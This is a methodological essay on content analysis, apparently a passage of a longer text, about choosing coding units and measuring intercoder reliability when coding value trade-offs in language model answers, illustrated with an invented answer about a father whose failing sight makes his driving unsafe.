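# Choosing and testing coding units for value trade-offs in language model answers

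## Value conflicts in model answers and the units used to code them

Content analysis is the systematic coding of texts by explicit rules, so that others can repeat the work. Researchers divide texts into pieces, and trained readers (coders) give each piece a code from a fixed list. A newspaper story might get the code "crime" or "trade". *Content Analysis*, Card's lesson for public health students at Simon Fraser University, traces the method from Harold Lasswell's studies of propaganda in the Second World War to Bernard Berelson's codification of 1952. Many of the current rules come from Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, who first published his textbook in 1980. *Classical quantitative content analysis* (Benoit, 2012) lists the parts of a study as unitizing (marking off the segments of text that interest the analyst), sampling, coding, summarizing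 the codes as figures, and drawing inferences from them. Every figure depends on the unitizing, because coders can count only the segments it produces.

The method also applies to text written by language models, the programs behind chatbots. People ask these programs for advice on matters where two values conflict, such as honesty and kindness, or privacy and safety. A value trade-off is a passage or answer in which serving one value means giving up some of another. A researcher with a few hundred such answers will want to know which value took priority in each. This is easy to code when the whole answer is "yes" or "no", but much harder when the answer runs to several paragraphs, with arguments on both sides, a recommendation and a caveat.

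### An example answer

Suppose a user writes that their father still drives although his sight is failing, and he has asked them not to tell his doctor. The user asks whether to tell the doctor anyway. The table shows an invented answer in twelve segments. To keep the arithmetic simple, each segment, including headings, counts as ten words, so the answer is 120 words long.

| Segment | Words | Form | Content |
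|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | Sentence | Sympathy: this is a hard position to be in |
| 2 | 11–20 | Heading | Your father's independence |
| 3 | 21–30 | Bullet | He is an adult and makes his own medical decisions |
| 4 | 31–40 | Bullet | He asked you to keep this private |
| 5 | 41–50 | Bullet | Driving lets him shop and see friends without help |
| 6 | 51–60 | Heading | Safety on the road |
| 7 | 61–70 | Bullet | Poor sight makes a crash more likely, and he could be hurt |
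| 8 | 71–80 | Bullet | Other road users never agreed to that risk |
| 9 | 81–90 | Sentence | Advice: ask him to have his eyes tested |
| 10 | 91–100 | Sentence | Advice: tell the doctor if he refuses |
| 11 | 101–110 | Sentence | Caveat: laws on unfit drivers differ from place to place |
| 12 | 111–120 | Sentence | Offer of more help |

The competing values are the father's autonomy (his freedom to run his own life and decide who knows about his eyes) and safety, both his own and other people's.

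### Why "which value won?" is hard to code

One coder might compare how much space the answer gives each value. Autonomy has a heading and three bullets (40 words) and safety has a heading and two bullets (30 words), so autonomy wins. Another coder might go by the last piece of advice, which is to tell the doctor against the father's wishes, and conclude that safety wins. A third could fairly object that neither has won yet, because the user can follow the advice and keep the father's secret if the father agrees to an eye test, but has to reveal it if he refuses. On this reading, the winner depends on what the father does next, which a coder can't determine by reading the answer more carefully.

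Segment 9 is hard to code because asking the father, rather than going behind his back, respects his autonomy, but the point of the eye test is safety. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, Krippendorff wants the codes for any one attribute to exclude each other. A coder who has only "autonomy" and "safety" to choose from must therefore pick one. Suppose both coders give segments 2 to 5 to autonomy, segments 6 to 8 and segment 10 to safety, and no value code to segments 1, 11 and 12. Each value then has four segments, so the code for segment 9, a single sentence, determines which value leads by five to four in the whole answer.

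The caveat in segment 11 poses a smaller difficulty, because a coder could reasonably read it in two ways. It could be a real qualification of the advice to tell the doctor, so that safety takes priority less clearly than it seemed to, or a routine addition that leaves the advice unchanged. Its wording doesn't favour either value.

These difficulties arise because coders have to infer some of what they code. *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002) describes a common distinction between manifest content, which is on the surface of a text, and latent content, which lies beneath it. The number of bullets for autonomy is manifest, but whether autonomy "won" is latent. The paper cites the methodologists James Potter and Deborah Levine-Donnerstein's point that coders bring their own interpretation to latent content, so researchers have all the more reason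 to show that different coders interpret it alike. They can show this only if the coders were looking at the same piece of text, with the same surrounding text in view.

### Sampling, recording and context units

For this purpose Krippendorff (2004), in *Content Analysis*, the second edition of his textbook, distinguishes sampling units, recording units and context units.

A sampling unit is one item that the researcher draws for study. The University of Helsinki teaching page *quantitative communication* gives the example of a study that samples from all the covers of *Time* magazine since 1923, where each cover is a sampling unit. In the example of the father, the sampling unit is the user's question together with the whole twelve-segment answer. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a researcher who asks it twenty times has twenty sampling units. Those twenty would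 support a conclusion about how the model answers this question, but the researcher would have to sample questions as well to draw a conclusion about its advice to families in general.

A recording unit, also called a coding unit, is the piece of text that receives a code. Segment 10, the advice to tell the doctor if the father refuses, could be a recording unit with the code "safety". The researcher could also make the whole answer the recording unit. It would then be the same as the sampling unit, and the answer would get one code instead of twelve. Some researchers set recording units by a mechanical rule, such as one sentence per unit, and others let coders judge where an idea begins and ends. Researchers then count these units, so a reader needs to know what a unit was to understand a statement such as "half of the units favoured safety".

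A context unit is the text that a coder may read to code a recording unit. Segment 10 shows why researchers need to specify one. A coder who sees only that segment learns that the user should tell a doctor something if a man refuses, but not what he might refuse or that he has asked for secrecy. That coder might reasonably give the segment no value code. The eye test is in segment 9, and the request for secrecy is in the user's question and segment 4. If the context unit is the question and the whole answer, the coder can see that the advice sacrifices the father's wish for the sake of safety. Coders don't code or count the context unit itself.

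Units that are easy to mark off can still be the wrong ones. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, gives the case of an analyst who divides a radio talk show into 30-second intervals. These are simple to count and look objective, but they may separate a question from its answer and leave pieces that nobody can interpret. The analyst may not know whether or how often this has happened. A rule that puts segments 9 and 10 into separate recording units, with no context, would split a two-step piece of advice in the same way. Such sentence-by-sentence coding might do little harm if the researcher only wants to know how often models mention road safety. Card therefore teaches students to choose all three kinds of unit to match the research question.

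Krippendorff is equally critical of the opposite approach, in which researchers pick out passages as they read. He grants that this is a natural way to follow an argument, but says the conclusions are uncertain unless someone tests whether other readers would pick out the same passages. He offers versions of his agreement measure for testing unit boundaries in this way.

### Reliability and validity

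Codes are reliable if other people would code the same text the same way, and valid if they capture what the researcher claims they capture. A study needs both, and people can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

Krippendorff separates three forms of reliability. Stability means that a coder who returns to the same answer later gives it the same code. Replicability, which others call reproducibility, means that different coders working independently from the same written instructions give the same codes. Accuracy means that the codes match a trusted standard. Evidence of accuracy is the strongest, but such standards are rare. The Comparative Manifesto Project, which codes the election programmes of political parties, has master codings for training, and Benoit compares coders' results with one of them. On the project's left-right index, which can run from −100 to 100,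 the master coding gave 25.2 and the median of the test coders was 5.96. No master coding exists for the answer about the father, and anyone who wrote one would have to defend it against the three readings above. Studies of model answers can therefore usually show replicability at most.

To show that codes are reproducible, coders must work separately and rely only on the written instructions. Coders who discuss the hard cases and settle them by consensus will agree more often, but Krippendorff regards that extra agreement as deceptive because it no longer indicates that anyone else could reproduce the codes. Suppose two colleagues decide between themselves that the last piece of advice determines the winning value. Both will code the example as a win for safety, but a third coder who has only the manual won't know to apply that rule.

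Perfect reliability does not establish validity. Under the rule "the value with more bullets wins", any careful coder will report autonomy for the example, by three bullets to two, and coders will hardly ever disagree. But if the researcher then writes that the model advised the user to put the father's autonomy first, readers will be misled, because in segment 10 the model advises telling the doctor if he refuses the test. The rule measures how many bullets each value gets, while the researcher's claim is about what the model advised.

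Lombard and colleagues hold that reliability does not ensure validity, but that researchers cannot treat data as valid without it. If the code for an answer depends on who reads it, the code reflects the reader at least as much as the answer. Benoit describes validity, rather than reliability, as the usual objective of coding by hand. His emphasis seems right as a warning for value trade-offs. The quickest way to make coders agree on "which value won?" is to replace that question with something they can count, and researchers cannot tell from a high agreement figure that the question has changed.

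### Krippendorff's alpha and its cut-offs

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of units to which two coders gave the same code. This percentage overstates reliability because it includes agreement by chance. Lombard and colleagues point out that two coders who sort 100 units into two categories without instructions or any idea of what to look for will still agree about half of the time.

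Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it, the general form is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the extent to which coders gave different codes to the same units. Expected disagreement is the extent to which the codes would differ if chance alone had determined which unit got which code. It is calculated as how often two codes would differ if drawn at random from all the codes the coders assigned, including repeats.

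Alpha is 1 when the coders never disagree and 0 when they disagree as much as expected by chance. It falls below 0 when they disagree more than that, which suggests that they are following different rules. That could happen here if one coder always named the value that got more space in the answer and the other always named the value behind the final advice.

Krippendorff gives an example in which two coders, Meg and Owen, each code ten items as 0 or 1. If the items are ten model answers, 1 could mean "safety won" and 0 "autonomy won". Meg and Owen agree on six answers and disagree on four, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Together they assigned twenty codes, fourteen 0s and six 1s. The chance that two codes drawn from these twenty will differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095, which means that the coders' 60 per cent agreement is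 barely better than chance.

The gap can be wider still when one code is much more common than the other. In Lombard and colleagues' illustration of two older measures, two coders both answer "yes" for 81 units out of 100, both answer "no" for one, and split on the remaining 18, so they agree on 82 per cent of the units. Alpha for the same figures works out at 0.005, because coders who each say "yes" nine times in ten would agree about that often without reading anything. A study of model answers would have this problem if nearly all of them were coded as favouring safety.

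The formula also assumes that the units are suitable. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require them to be independent of each other and to come from something close to a random sample of the material. The twelve segments of one answer meet neither condition. If two coders both read heading 2 as a plea for autonomy, they will very likely code the three bullets beneath it the same way, so their four agreements are little more evidence of reliability than one would be.

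The minimum acceptable alpha is set by convention, not calculation. The usual cut-offs come from the section on standards for data reliability in Krippendorff's textbook. Researchers may rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.800, should draw only tentative conclusions from codes between 0.667 and 0.800, and should set aside codes with a lower alpha. They have reason to require a higher alpha when errors would have serious consequences. Lombard and colleagues found no established standard for agreement measures in general. They cite a review of rules of thumb by Kimberly Neuendorf, who concluded that 0.90 would be acceptable to everyone and 0.80 would be acceptable in most situations, with great disagreement about anything below that. They add that exploratory work often uses 0.70.

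An alpha close to a cut-off needs careful reading. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated 40 newspaper articles on a scale from 0 (the challenger in an election is a sure loser) to 3 (a likely winner). Alpha was 0.76, which falls in the tentative band. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the ratings 10,000 times and estimated a 95 per cent interval of 0.71 to 0.81 for the alpha of the whole body of articles. There was about a 95 per cent probability that the true figure was below 0.80, and about a 1 per cent probability that it was below 0.70. This alpha also depended on treating the ratings as ranks, so that a 2 against a 3 counted as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 3. When they treated the same ratings as unordered categories, in which every mismatch counts equally, alpha dropped to 0.48. A researcher who codes the father's answer on a scale from "clearly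 autonomy" to "clearly safety" can therefore expect a different alpha from one who offers coders the same options as separate labels, even if the coders make exactly the same choices.

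## How social scientists have coded values and value conflicts in text

Social scientists coded values in speeches, broadcasts and editorials decades before chatbots existed. Some counted how often a text mentions a value. Others rewrote a text's sentences as short statements about what is good or bad, or rated how far a passage connects different points of view. These methods use different recording units, and the results can show a conflict between two values only if a single unit can include both.

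### Counting how often a value appears

Content analysis began with counting. Franzosi's *Content Analysis Introduction* quotes the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who wrote in 1959 that frequency counts had been the main activity of content analysts in the 1930s and 1940s. Lasswell's analyses were counts of symbols.

The psychologist Milton Rokeach brought values into this tradition in 1973, when he singled out freedom and equality as the two values that matter for the major political ideologies. *Values in Presidential Inaugural Addresses*, a later test of his theory, describes socialists as endorsing both values, fascists as rejecting both, supporters of capitalism as endorsing freedom but rejecting equality, and communists as stressing equality to the exclusion of freedom.

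To test Rokeach's theory, blind raters coded 50 inaugural addresses by American presidents, from Washington to Reagan, for eight values: economy, equality, freedom, justice, morality, peace, power and religion. Their reliabilities ranged from 0.88 to 0.92. A factor analysis, which looks for values that tend to rise and fall together, found two basic dimensions, the number the theory predicts. So raters can agree closely about which values a speech invokes, and their ratings can be used to compare speeches.

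Counts of value mentions can't show what a speaker would give up. The invented sentences "Freedom must sometimes give way to equality" and "Equality must sometimes give way to freedom" each mention both values once, so their counts are identical, although they rank the values in opposite orders. A larger sample wouldn't help, because when the recording unit is a single mention, no unit contains both values and the words "give way to" that connect them. Coding by quasi-sentence, the unit used for party manifestos, has the same limit whenever the two values fall into separate statements.

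Rokeach's scheme gets around this by treating emphasis as a sign of priority. This is reasonable for a large body of political writing, where an author who keeps praising freedom and dismissing equality probably puts freedom first. It is riskier for a single piece of advice, because someone about to recommend overriding a person's wishes may spend several sentences acknowledging those wishes, and the losing value then gets more mentions than the winning one.

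In the answer about the father who still drives, a coder who counts only values named explicitly finds a tie, with "independence" in heading 2 and "safety" in heading 6. A coder who counts every segment that gives a value as a reason finds four for autonomy (segments 2 to 5) and three for safety (segments 6 to 8). Segment 10 advises the user to tell the doctor if the father refuses the eye test. Advising the user to respect the father's decision instead would reverse the advice but leave both counts the same.

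The coder could also count segment 10 as a mention. The original answer would then have four segments for each value, and the altered one would have five for autonomy and three for safety. Each value's count would change with the advice, but only by one, so the decision whether to tell the doctor would have the same weight as the bullet about shopping and seeing friends. Merging the three autonomy bullets into one sentence would lower the autonomy count by two.

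### Rewriting sentences as assertions

In *Evaluative Assertion Analysis*, Osgood, Saporta and Nunnally (1956) wanted to measure how favourably a message treats the people, countries and institutions it discusses. They worked mostly on excerpts from Voice of America, the BBC and Radio Moscow. Their recording unit is the assertion, a statement that connects an actor to a complement through a verb. Coders construct assertions from the text rather than marking them off in it. "The crafty X" becomes "X / is / crafty", and "X has denounced the unfair Y" becomes two assertions, that Y is unfair and that X has denounced Y.

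The work has four stages. Coders first find the attitude objects, which are names or terms that people judge differently, such as "socialism" or "New York City". They replace these with meaningless letters, so a sentence in which the American diplomat Dulles warns the French becomes one in which GT warns CX. The masking keeps later coders from scoring their own opinions of Dulles or France. It would be less effective on the father's answer, because a coder can recognise safety from a bullet point about crashes even with the word removed.

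In the second stage coders rewrite the masked text as assertions. In the third they score the verb (the connector) from +3 for a full association to −3 for a full separation. "Is" scores +3, "tried to protect" +2 and "may be" +1. They also score the complement from +3 to −3 if it is a term that all speakers must understand as good or bad, such as "fair play" or "atrocities". The last stage is arithmetic:

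evaluation of an object = sum of (connector × complement) / sum of connectors, ignoring their signs

Osgood and colleagues give an example of an object with four such assertions. The connectors are +1, +3, −1 and −3, and the complements are +2, +3, +1 and −3. The products are 2, 9, −1 and 9, which add up to 19. Dividing this by 8, the sum of the connectors ignoring their signs, gives the object a score of about +2.4 on a scale from −3 to +3. The last assertion contributes +9 because it firmly separates the object from something very bad.

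Reliability was good for such an elaborate procedure. Seven coders separately turned a masked Radio Moscow text into assertions, and one person then did all the scoring. The researchers compared how each pair of coders ranked ten attitude objects from most to least favourable, and the correlations ran from 0.71 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. A coder placed an object on the opposite side of neutral from everyone else only once.

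Finding the attitude objects was harder. Osgood and colleagues counted a match only when both coders marked exactly the same words, so "European Army" did not match "European Army Treaty". Pairs of coders agreed on 64 to 80 per cent. With a simpler instruction, to mask everything that would reveal who, what or where, every pair agreed on at least 77 per cent. But the coders had already trained on the longer procedure, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

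Two of their findings count against using the method on single model answers. Coders' scores were generally more stable for objects that appeared in many assertions. The object with the most assertions, about 62 per coder, had an average deviation of 0.18 scale points. Two others had only about six assertions each, with deviations of 0.87 and 0.23, so a short text may give a stable score or a very unstable one. The method is also slow. Six coders took about six hours to code 4,800 words, or 133 words per coder per hour. At that rate, 300 answers as short as the one about the father would take one coder about 270 hours. Coders worked about three times as fast when they did most of the steps in their heads, but correlations between them dropped as low as 0.44.

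The method's scoring rules make it hard to apply to trade-offs, even though an assertion has room for two values. Osgood and colleagues left out assertions that join two terms of agreed meaning, such as "Humility is a fine trait", because they wanted to learn about attitude objects. Their rules would probably also exclude "Safety outweighs independence", since nearly everyone thinks that both are good.

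A researcher could instead treat safety and independence as attitude objects. Coders would then enter "safety outweighs independence" twice, once for each object, with the second entry reversed to read "independence is outweighed by safety". Suppose they score the connector as −3 and other assertions have put both values at +2. The assertion then adds −6 to each value's total. "Independence outweighs safety" would add the same amounts, so the scores show that the two values conflict but not which one prevails.

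The rule for conditional sentences discards a different kind of information. For "If A is good, B will hire A", coders write down that A is good or is not, and that B will hire A or will not. A later coder keeps whichever alternative fits the evaluations in the rest of the message. This makes sense for a broadcaster with fixed sympathies. In the father's answer, segment 10 would produce the alternatives "he refuses the test" and "he does not refuse the test". If the rest of the answer is favorable to him and the coder counts an eye test as a good thing, refusing doesn't fit, so the coder crosses out the condition under which safety takes priority over his wish for secrecy.

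*A Theory of Evaluative Discourse* (van Cuilenburg, Kleinnijenhuis and de Ridder, 1986) loosened the restriction on what an assertion may contain. It splits sentences into "nuclear sentences", each about the relation between two "meaning objects", which can be abstract notions such as "the good" as well as political actors. A nuclear sentence still either associates its two objects or separates them. To code trade-offs, coders would need a connector that records priority and keeps the condition, for example "safety / takes priority over / his wish for secrecy / if he refuses the test". This would keep the 1956 method's useful three-part unit but drop the averaging.

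### Scoring how a passage connects viewpoints

Integrative complexity scoring is the only one of these methods in which coders look directly for trade-offs. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, describe it as a rating from 1 to 7 with two components, differentiation and integration. Differentiation means that the writer recognizes more than one dimension of an issue or more than one perspective on it. Integration requires differentiation and means that the writer connects those dimensions or perspectives, for instance by describing a trade-off or finding a synthesis.

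The descriptions in the table follow *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (1992). The examples are invented. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for passages that imply the next level but don't spell it out.

| Score | What the scorer finds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One viewpoint, applied without qualification | A man who can't see properly must not drive. |
| 3 | At least two viewpoints, with no connection between them | Driving keeps him independent. It also puts other people at risk. |
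| 5 | An explicit connection, such as a trade-off | The longer you protect his independence, the more risk other drivers carry, so either choice costs something. |
| 7 | A general principle that explains the specific connections and their limits | How far his wish should count depends on who bears the risk. It settles the matter when only he could be hurt, counts for less when others could be, and the balance shifts again as his sight changes. |

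The usual recording unit is a paragraph. In studies of books and newspapers, researchers decide in advance how many paragraphs they need from each source or period and draw them at random. They remove anything that might identify the source before other researchers score the paragraphs.

The University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, which explain the official scores for sets of practice paragraphs, exclude pure description, quotations and clichés from scoring. A paragraph that only reports events gets no score, but a few evaluative words can make it scorable. For example, one description of events involving a pope gets a 1 because the author calls him gracious. The scorer must also find the viewpoints in the passage itself rather than supply them. The exclusions of description and clichés matter for model answers, which often contain factual bullets, stock expressions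 of sympathy and offers of further help. Segments 1 and 12 of the father's answer would add nothing to its score.

Under the guidelines, scorers also don't reward length for its own sake. A paragraph with many distinct viewpoints gets no more than 3 if the author doesn't connect them, and a list of reasons for a single opinion doesn't count as differentiation. A passage on the trade-offs behind the Chinese economy gets a 5, while one that only loosely sets economics against political popularity gets a 4.

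Suedfeld and colleagues consider coders qualified when they reach 85 per cent agreement with an expert, or a correlation of 0.85. Most reach this standard by the end of a workshop lasting up to two weeks. For people training themselves, the University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!* (2005) says to read an introductory chapter and the manual, score the practice paragraphs, and then take a test alone. They need a reliability of at least 0.85 against the recorded scores, and independent scorers in a study must reach the same reliability with each other.

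Both versions of this standard can overstate how closely a trainee agrees with the expert. A trainee who scores every paragraph exactly one point above the expert has a correlation of 1 with the expert, even though none of their scores match. Percentage agreement avoids this problem, but chance inflates it when most scores fall in a narrow range. Suedfeld and colleagues report that in most studies using an early version of the method, in which people completed set sentences, the majority of scores lay between 1 and 2. A study of model answers that adopts the 0.85 standard should therefore also report alpha.

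The expert scores used to test coders are not entirely fixed either. The guidelines accept "4 or 5" for one practice paragraph. Another was scored 3 for years, until participants in a May 2000 workshop decided that its last sentence hinted at an overall framework. It is now scored "3 or 4".

### What a complexity score shows about a value conflict

Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the 1992 chapter, used the scale to study how people with different political commitments reason. In a sample from a political elite, Tetlock (1984) found that moderate socialists discussed policy in more complex terms than moderate conservatives. Extreme socialists and extreme conservatives scored lower than both, and did not differ significantly from each other. These differences remained when he controlled for a range of other beliefs and attitudes.

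Tetlock explained the results with a "value pluralism" model that draws on Rokeach's two values. Rokeach's scheme suggests that someone who cares about both freedom and equality will often find that a policy serves one at the expense of the other and have to work out how to combine them, while someone who puts one value far above the other can decide without much weighing. That would fit the low scores at both extremes, if people there tend to give one value clear priority. Tetlock continued this line of work, and Suedfeld and colleagues cite a 1986 paper of his as an example of research on complexity, value conflict and ideology.

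In this research, the complexity score indicates how people handle a conflict, so the researcher has to learn their political position in some other way. The University of British Columbia's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research* says the measure looks at the structure of thoughts "while ignoring the contents". An author who recognises a trade-off between freedom and equality can get a 5 whichever one they choose.

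The answer about the father shows the same thing. It presents his independence and the danger on the road as separate considerations, which is enough for a 3. It then connects them by advising the user to ask him first to have his eyes tested, and to tell the doctor only if he refuses. This connection is implicit, because the answer never says outright that it limits one value for the sake of the other, so a 4 seems right. A stricter scorer could stay at 3, because the guidelines give no credit for a simple "if this, then that" rule. In either case, changing segment 10 to "respect his decision if he refuses" doesn't change the score, because the answer has the same structure even though the father's autonomy now wins.

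Scorers of model answers also need to watch for effects of style. Suedfeld and colleagues mention research in which complexity scores rose with word count, sentence length and the use of long words, although these accounted for only a small part of the variation. They also report higher scores for texts written with time to plan. Researchers would have to check whether these findings, which come from human authors, hold for models. A model that habitually sets out considerations under two headings could get a 3 for nearly every answer, whether or not the user's question involved a hard choice. The score would still describe the text fairly, but it would be a poor basis for claims about how the model reasons.

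The score also depends on how much text the scorer treats as one passage. Suppose a scorer splits the answer about the father into three parts: the list under "Your father's independence", the list under "Safety on the road", and the closing advice with its caveat. Each list gives reasons for only one point of view, so by the guidelines' logic each gets a 1. The advice might get a 2 for the qualification "if he refuses". The average is about 1.3, compared with 3 or 4 for the whole answer, because no single part presents both values as considerations to weigh.

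## Choosing the unit: fixed pieces of text or passages of meaning

Scorers who divide the answer about the father into three parts give it an average complexity of about 1.3, while those who read it whole give it a 3 or a 4, so researchers need a reason for how they divide answers. The basic choice is between fixed units, set by a mechanical rule such as "one sentence" or "one bullet", and units of meaning, whose boundaries the coder judges. Anyone can reproduce fixed units, but they may cut an idea in half. Units of meaning can avoid this, though two coders may disagree about where one ends.

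### Five ways to define a unit

Krippendorff's textbook distinguishes physical, syntactical, categorial, propositional and thematic units. Benoit's (2011) lecture slides, *Classical Content Analysis*, list the same five kinds. The table applies each kind to the answer about the father.

| Kind of unit | What sets its limits | Units in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Length, time or size | Four blocks of 30 words: segments 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12 |
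| Syntactical | Grammar and layout, such as words, sentences or paragraphs | Ten units, if each sentence and bullet counts and headings don't |
| Categorial | Reference to something the researcher has named in advance | Every reference to the father's wish for secrecy: segment 4, and perhaps segment 10 |
| Propositional | The separate claims within a sentence | Two units from segment 7: poor sight makes a crash more likely, and he could be hurt |
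| Thematic | A pattern of content that the researcher has described | The passage where one value gives way to the other: segments 9 and 10, or a longer stretch |

The physical blocks are the least useful here. The block from segment 4 to segment 6 joins two reasons for autonomy to the heading for safety, and the last block begins with the advice to tell the doctor "if he refuses" but leaves out the eye test he might refuse. Sentences and bullets avoid the first problem, but they still separate the eye test from the advice about the doctor.

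Categorial units need not cover the whole text. A coder looking for references to secrecy skips the rest. But if the category is a value such as safety, the coder has to decide that a passage is about safety to mark it, so dividing the text and coding it become a single decision.

Propositional units suit sentences that make several claims, but they can separate a piece of advice from its condition. Thematic units are the only ones in the table that a researcher can define as trade-offs from the start. But even careful coders may mark different passages. One might stop at segment 10, another might include the caveat about local law in segment 11, and a third might go back to segment 4 because it contains the wish that is outweighed.

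### Matching the unit to the phenomenon

In *Segmenting the Data*, a textbook chapter on analysing speech and writing, Geisler and Swarts advise researchers to choose the unit in which the phenomenon occurs. Jokes usually take more than one sentence to tell, so the sentence is a poor unit for studying them. Geisler and Swarts also want each unit to fit exactly one category of the coding scheme.

Their illustration is a stream of pets walking past an observer. If each unit contains one animal, coders can easily tell cats from dogs. If the units are too small, each contains only part of an animal, so coders disagree about what they are seeing, and two pieces of cat could come from one cat or two. If the units are too large, one unit can contain both a cat and a dog. Coders could handle such units consistently with a rule such as "code the unit as cat whenever it contains a cat", but they would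 then undercount dogs.

Both problems arise with value trade-offs. A coder who works sentence by sentence and codes segments 9 and 10 as safety will record two results for safety, although the model gave one piece of advice in two steps. Now suppose the answer also told the user not to hide the car keys, because the father should decide for himself when to stop driving. The model would then have favoured safety in one conflict and autonomy in another, and a single code for the whole answer would leave out one of these decisions. The rule "code safety if safety ever prevails" would make coders agree, but it would undercount autonomy, just as the other rule undercounts dogs.

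Geisler and Swarts look for a suitable unit by starting from clear cases. For example, a researcher who studies negotiation by email would pick a few negotiations that clearly succeeded or failed, note where each began and ended, and look for a unit of language that matches. They suggest noun phrases for studying what people refer to, clauses for the claims people make, and "topical chains" (runs of clauses on the same topic) for how far people develop a subject. For moves in a conversation, such as proposals and questions, they suggest the t-unit, a main clause and everything that depends on it.

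The t-unit is better than the clause for coding advice because it keeps the advice with its condition. "Tell the doctor if he refuses" is one t-unit, because "if he refuses" can't stand alone, but a coder who divides by clauses would split it. The eye test would still be in a different t-unit. Researchers would also have to adapt the procedure to model answers, because it begins with finding verbs that have subjects. Commands such as "tell the doctor" usually leave the subject out, and many headings have no verb.

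Geisler and Swarts divide the whole body of text before anyone codes it, so coders answer only one question at a time. Percentages are also easier to interpret if the units are similar in size. "Twenty per cent of the units concerned safety" means little if one unit is two sentences long and another is two pages.

They prefer rules so clear that coders would divide a text differently only if they were tired or inattentive. Under such rules, they see no need to measure boundary agreement, which is how far coders mark the same stretches of text as units. They quote Neuendorf, who calls for a separate reliability check on the units when coders have to use judgement. She found that few studies make one.

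Sometimes researchers can replace judgement with a rule. In an example that Geisler and Swarts take from Neuendorf, a researcher named Morris first defined a joke as a set of comments about a single target, and later as comments that made the audience laugh. Laughter is much easier to identify, but a joke that nobody laughs at no longer counts, so the new definition also changes what the study is about. A similar rule for trade-offs might select every sentence that contains "if" or "but". It would select segment 10, but also "If you like, I can help you write to him", which involves no trade-off. It would miss the trade-off in "Should he refuse, tell the doctor". A researcher would need to compare the rule's selections with coders' judgements before relying on it.

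### Quasi-sentences and natural sentences in party manifestos

The Comparative Manifesto Project uses units of meaning. Its coders divide election programmes into quasi-sentences, each of which is all or part of a sentence and states one policy proposition. They aim to record every proposition, whether a party writes in long sentences or short ones. The same concern applies to language models, since one model may put three reasons in a sentence where another uses three bullets.

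Benoit gives his students a five-sentence passage from a New Zealand manifesto, which the project's model solution divides into seven quasi-sentences. The two extra units come from one sentence that describes joblessness as a waste of productive effort (coded as productivity), supports full employment (economic goals) and supports the dignity of labour (support for labour groups).

How a coder divides the text changes each category's share of the total. Two of the seven quasi-sentences, or 29 per cent, have the code for economic orthodoxy. If the coder had to give each sentence one code, orthodoxy would have two of the five units, or 40 per cent. Productivity would fall from 14 per cent to zero unless the coder chose it for the sentence on jobs. In a long manifesto, such shifts may largely cancel out, provided that no category appears much more often than the others in sentences that contain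 several quasi-sentences.

Coders don't always agree on where quasi-sentences begin and end. Benoit reports that in one of the project's tests, coders' quasi-sentence counts for the same document had a standard deviation of 19. Even coders who reach the same total may have divided the text in different places.

*Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts* (Däubler, Benoit and colleagues, 2012) discusses a sentence in an Australian manifesto that calls for "production sustainability and its matching twin, environmental sustainability". The project's coder treated it as one quasi-sentence about protecting the environment. Däubler and colleagues point out that it could equally have been two, with the other about productivity. The coder's decision about where to divide the text determined whether the mention of productivity was recorded. This matters for trade-offs because writers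 often put competing values in the same sentence.

Däubler and colleagues say that people are highly unreliable at dividing text into quasi-sentences. They propose using natural sentences instead, which a computer can find from punctuation in the same way every time. They argue that if the two units give much the same picture of a party's policies, quasi-sentences have no benefit that would justify their unreliability.

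For *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study*, Benoit, Daubler and colleagues (2011) used scanned manifestos that trained project coders had already divided into quasi-sentences and coded by hand. They recorded each quasi-sentence's code, its length in words, and the natural sentence and paragraph that contained it. A natural sentence ended at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon, and each bullet counted as one sentence. They did not correct the original coders' boundaries.

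The resulting data cover 8,481 quasi-sentences in 57 categories, including one for uncoded text. Researchers can see which sentences contain several quasi-sentences and whether the codes within a sentence differ. If the codes are the same, giving the whole sentence one code loses no category but reduces the sentence's weight in the totals.

Däubler and colleagues also used results from an experiment by Daniela Braun, Slava Mikhaylov and Hermann Schmitt. The experiment used part of the British Liberal Democrats' 1999 manifesto for the European elections, which contains 83 natural sentences. The Euromanifestos Project had divided the same text into 112 quasi-sentences, about a third more. Däubler and colleagues argue from their comparisons that natural sentences are valid units for coding political texts.

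Däubler and colleagues take their evidence on how coders divide text from a training exercise. Coders who did especially badly were corrected and tried again, and the results use their second attempts instead of their first. Däubler and colleagues admit that this isn't a decisive experiment, although they know of no larger test of its kind. The corrections probably made the coders agree more than they otherwise would have, so this weakness doesn't undermine the case against quasi-sentences.

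The case is harder to extend to single model answers. Däubler and colleagues assume that coding is meant to produce totals for whole texts and that differences between individual units are of no interest. That is reasonable for a study of how often a model mentions safety in 300 answers, but not for deciding whether the model put safety first in the answer about the father. That result depends on segments 9 and 10, and errors in the other answers can't offset a mistake there.

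### Passages of meaning in interviews

Sociologists who code interviews have had the opposite problem, with units that are too short. *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013) draws on 101 interviews about economic policy research, which averaged 90 minutes and mostly ran to 20 to 30 pages of transcript. Sentences and single paragraphs were often too short to contain everything a person meant on a theme, because people digressed, returned to earlier points and answered some questions in several paragraphs.

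Campbell and colleagues therefore let coders mark passages of any length, which quickly made their codes hard to compare. The two coders would agree on the theme but mark different amounts of text. One would typically mark a single paragraph, while the other also marked the two or three before it to include the background.

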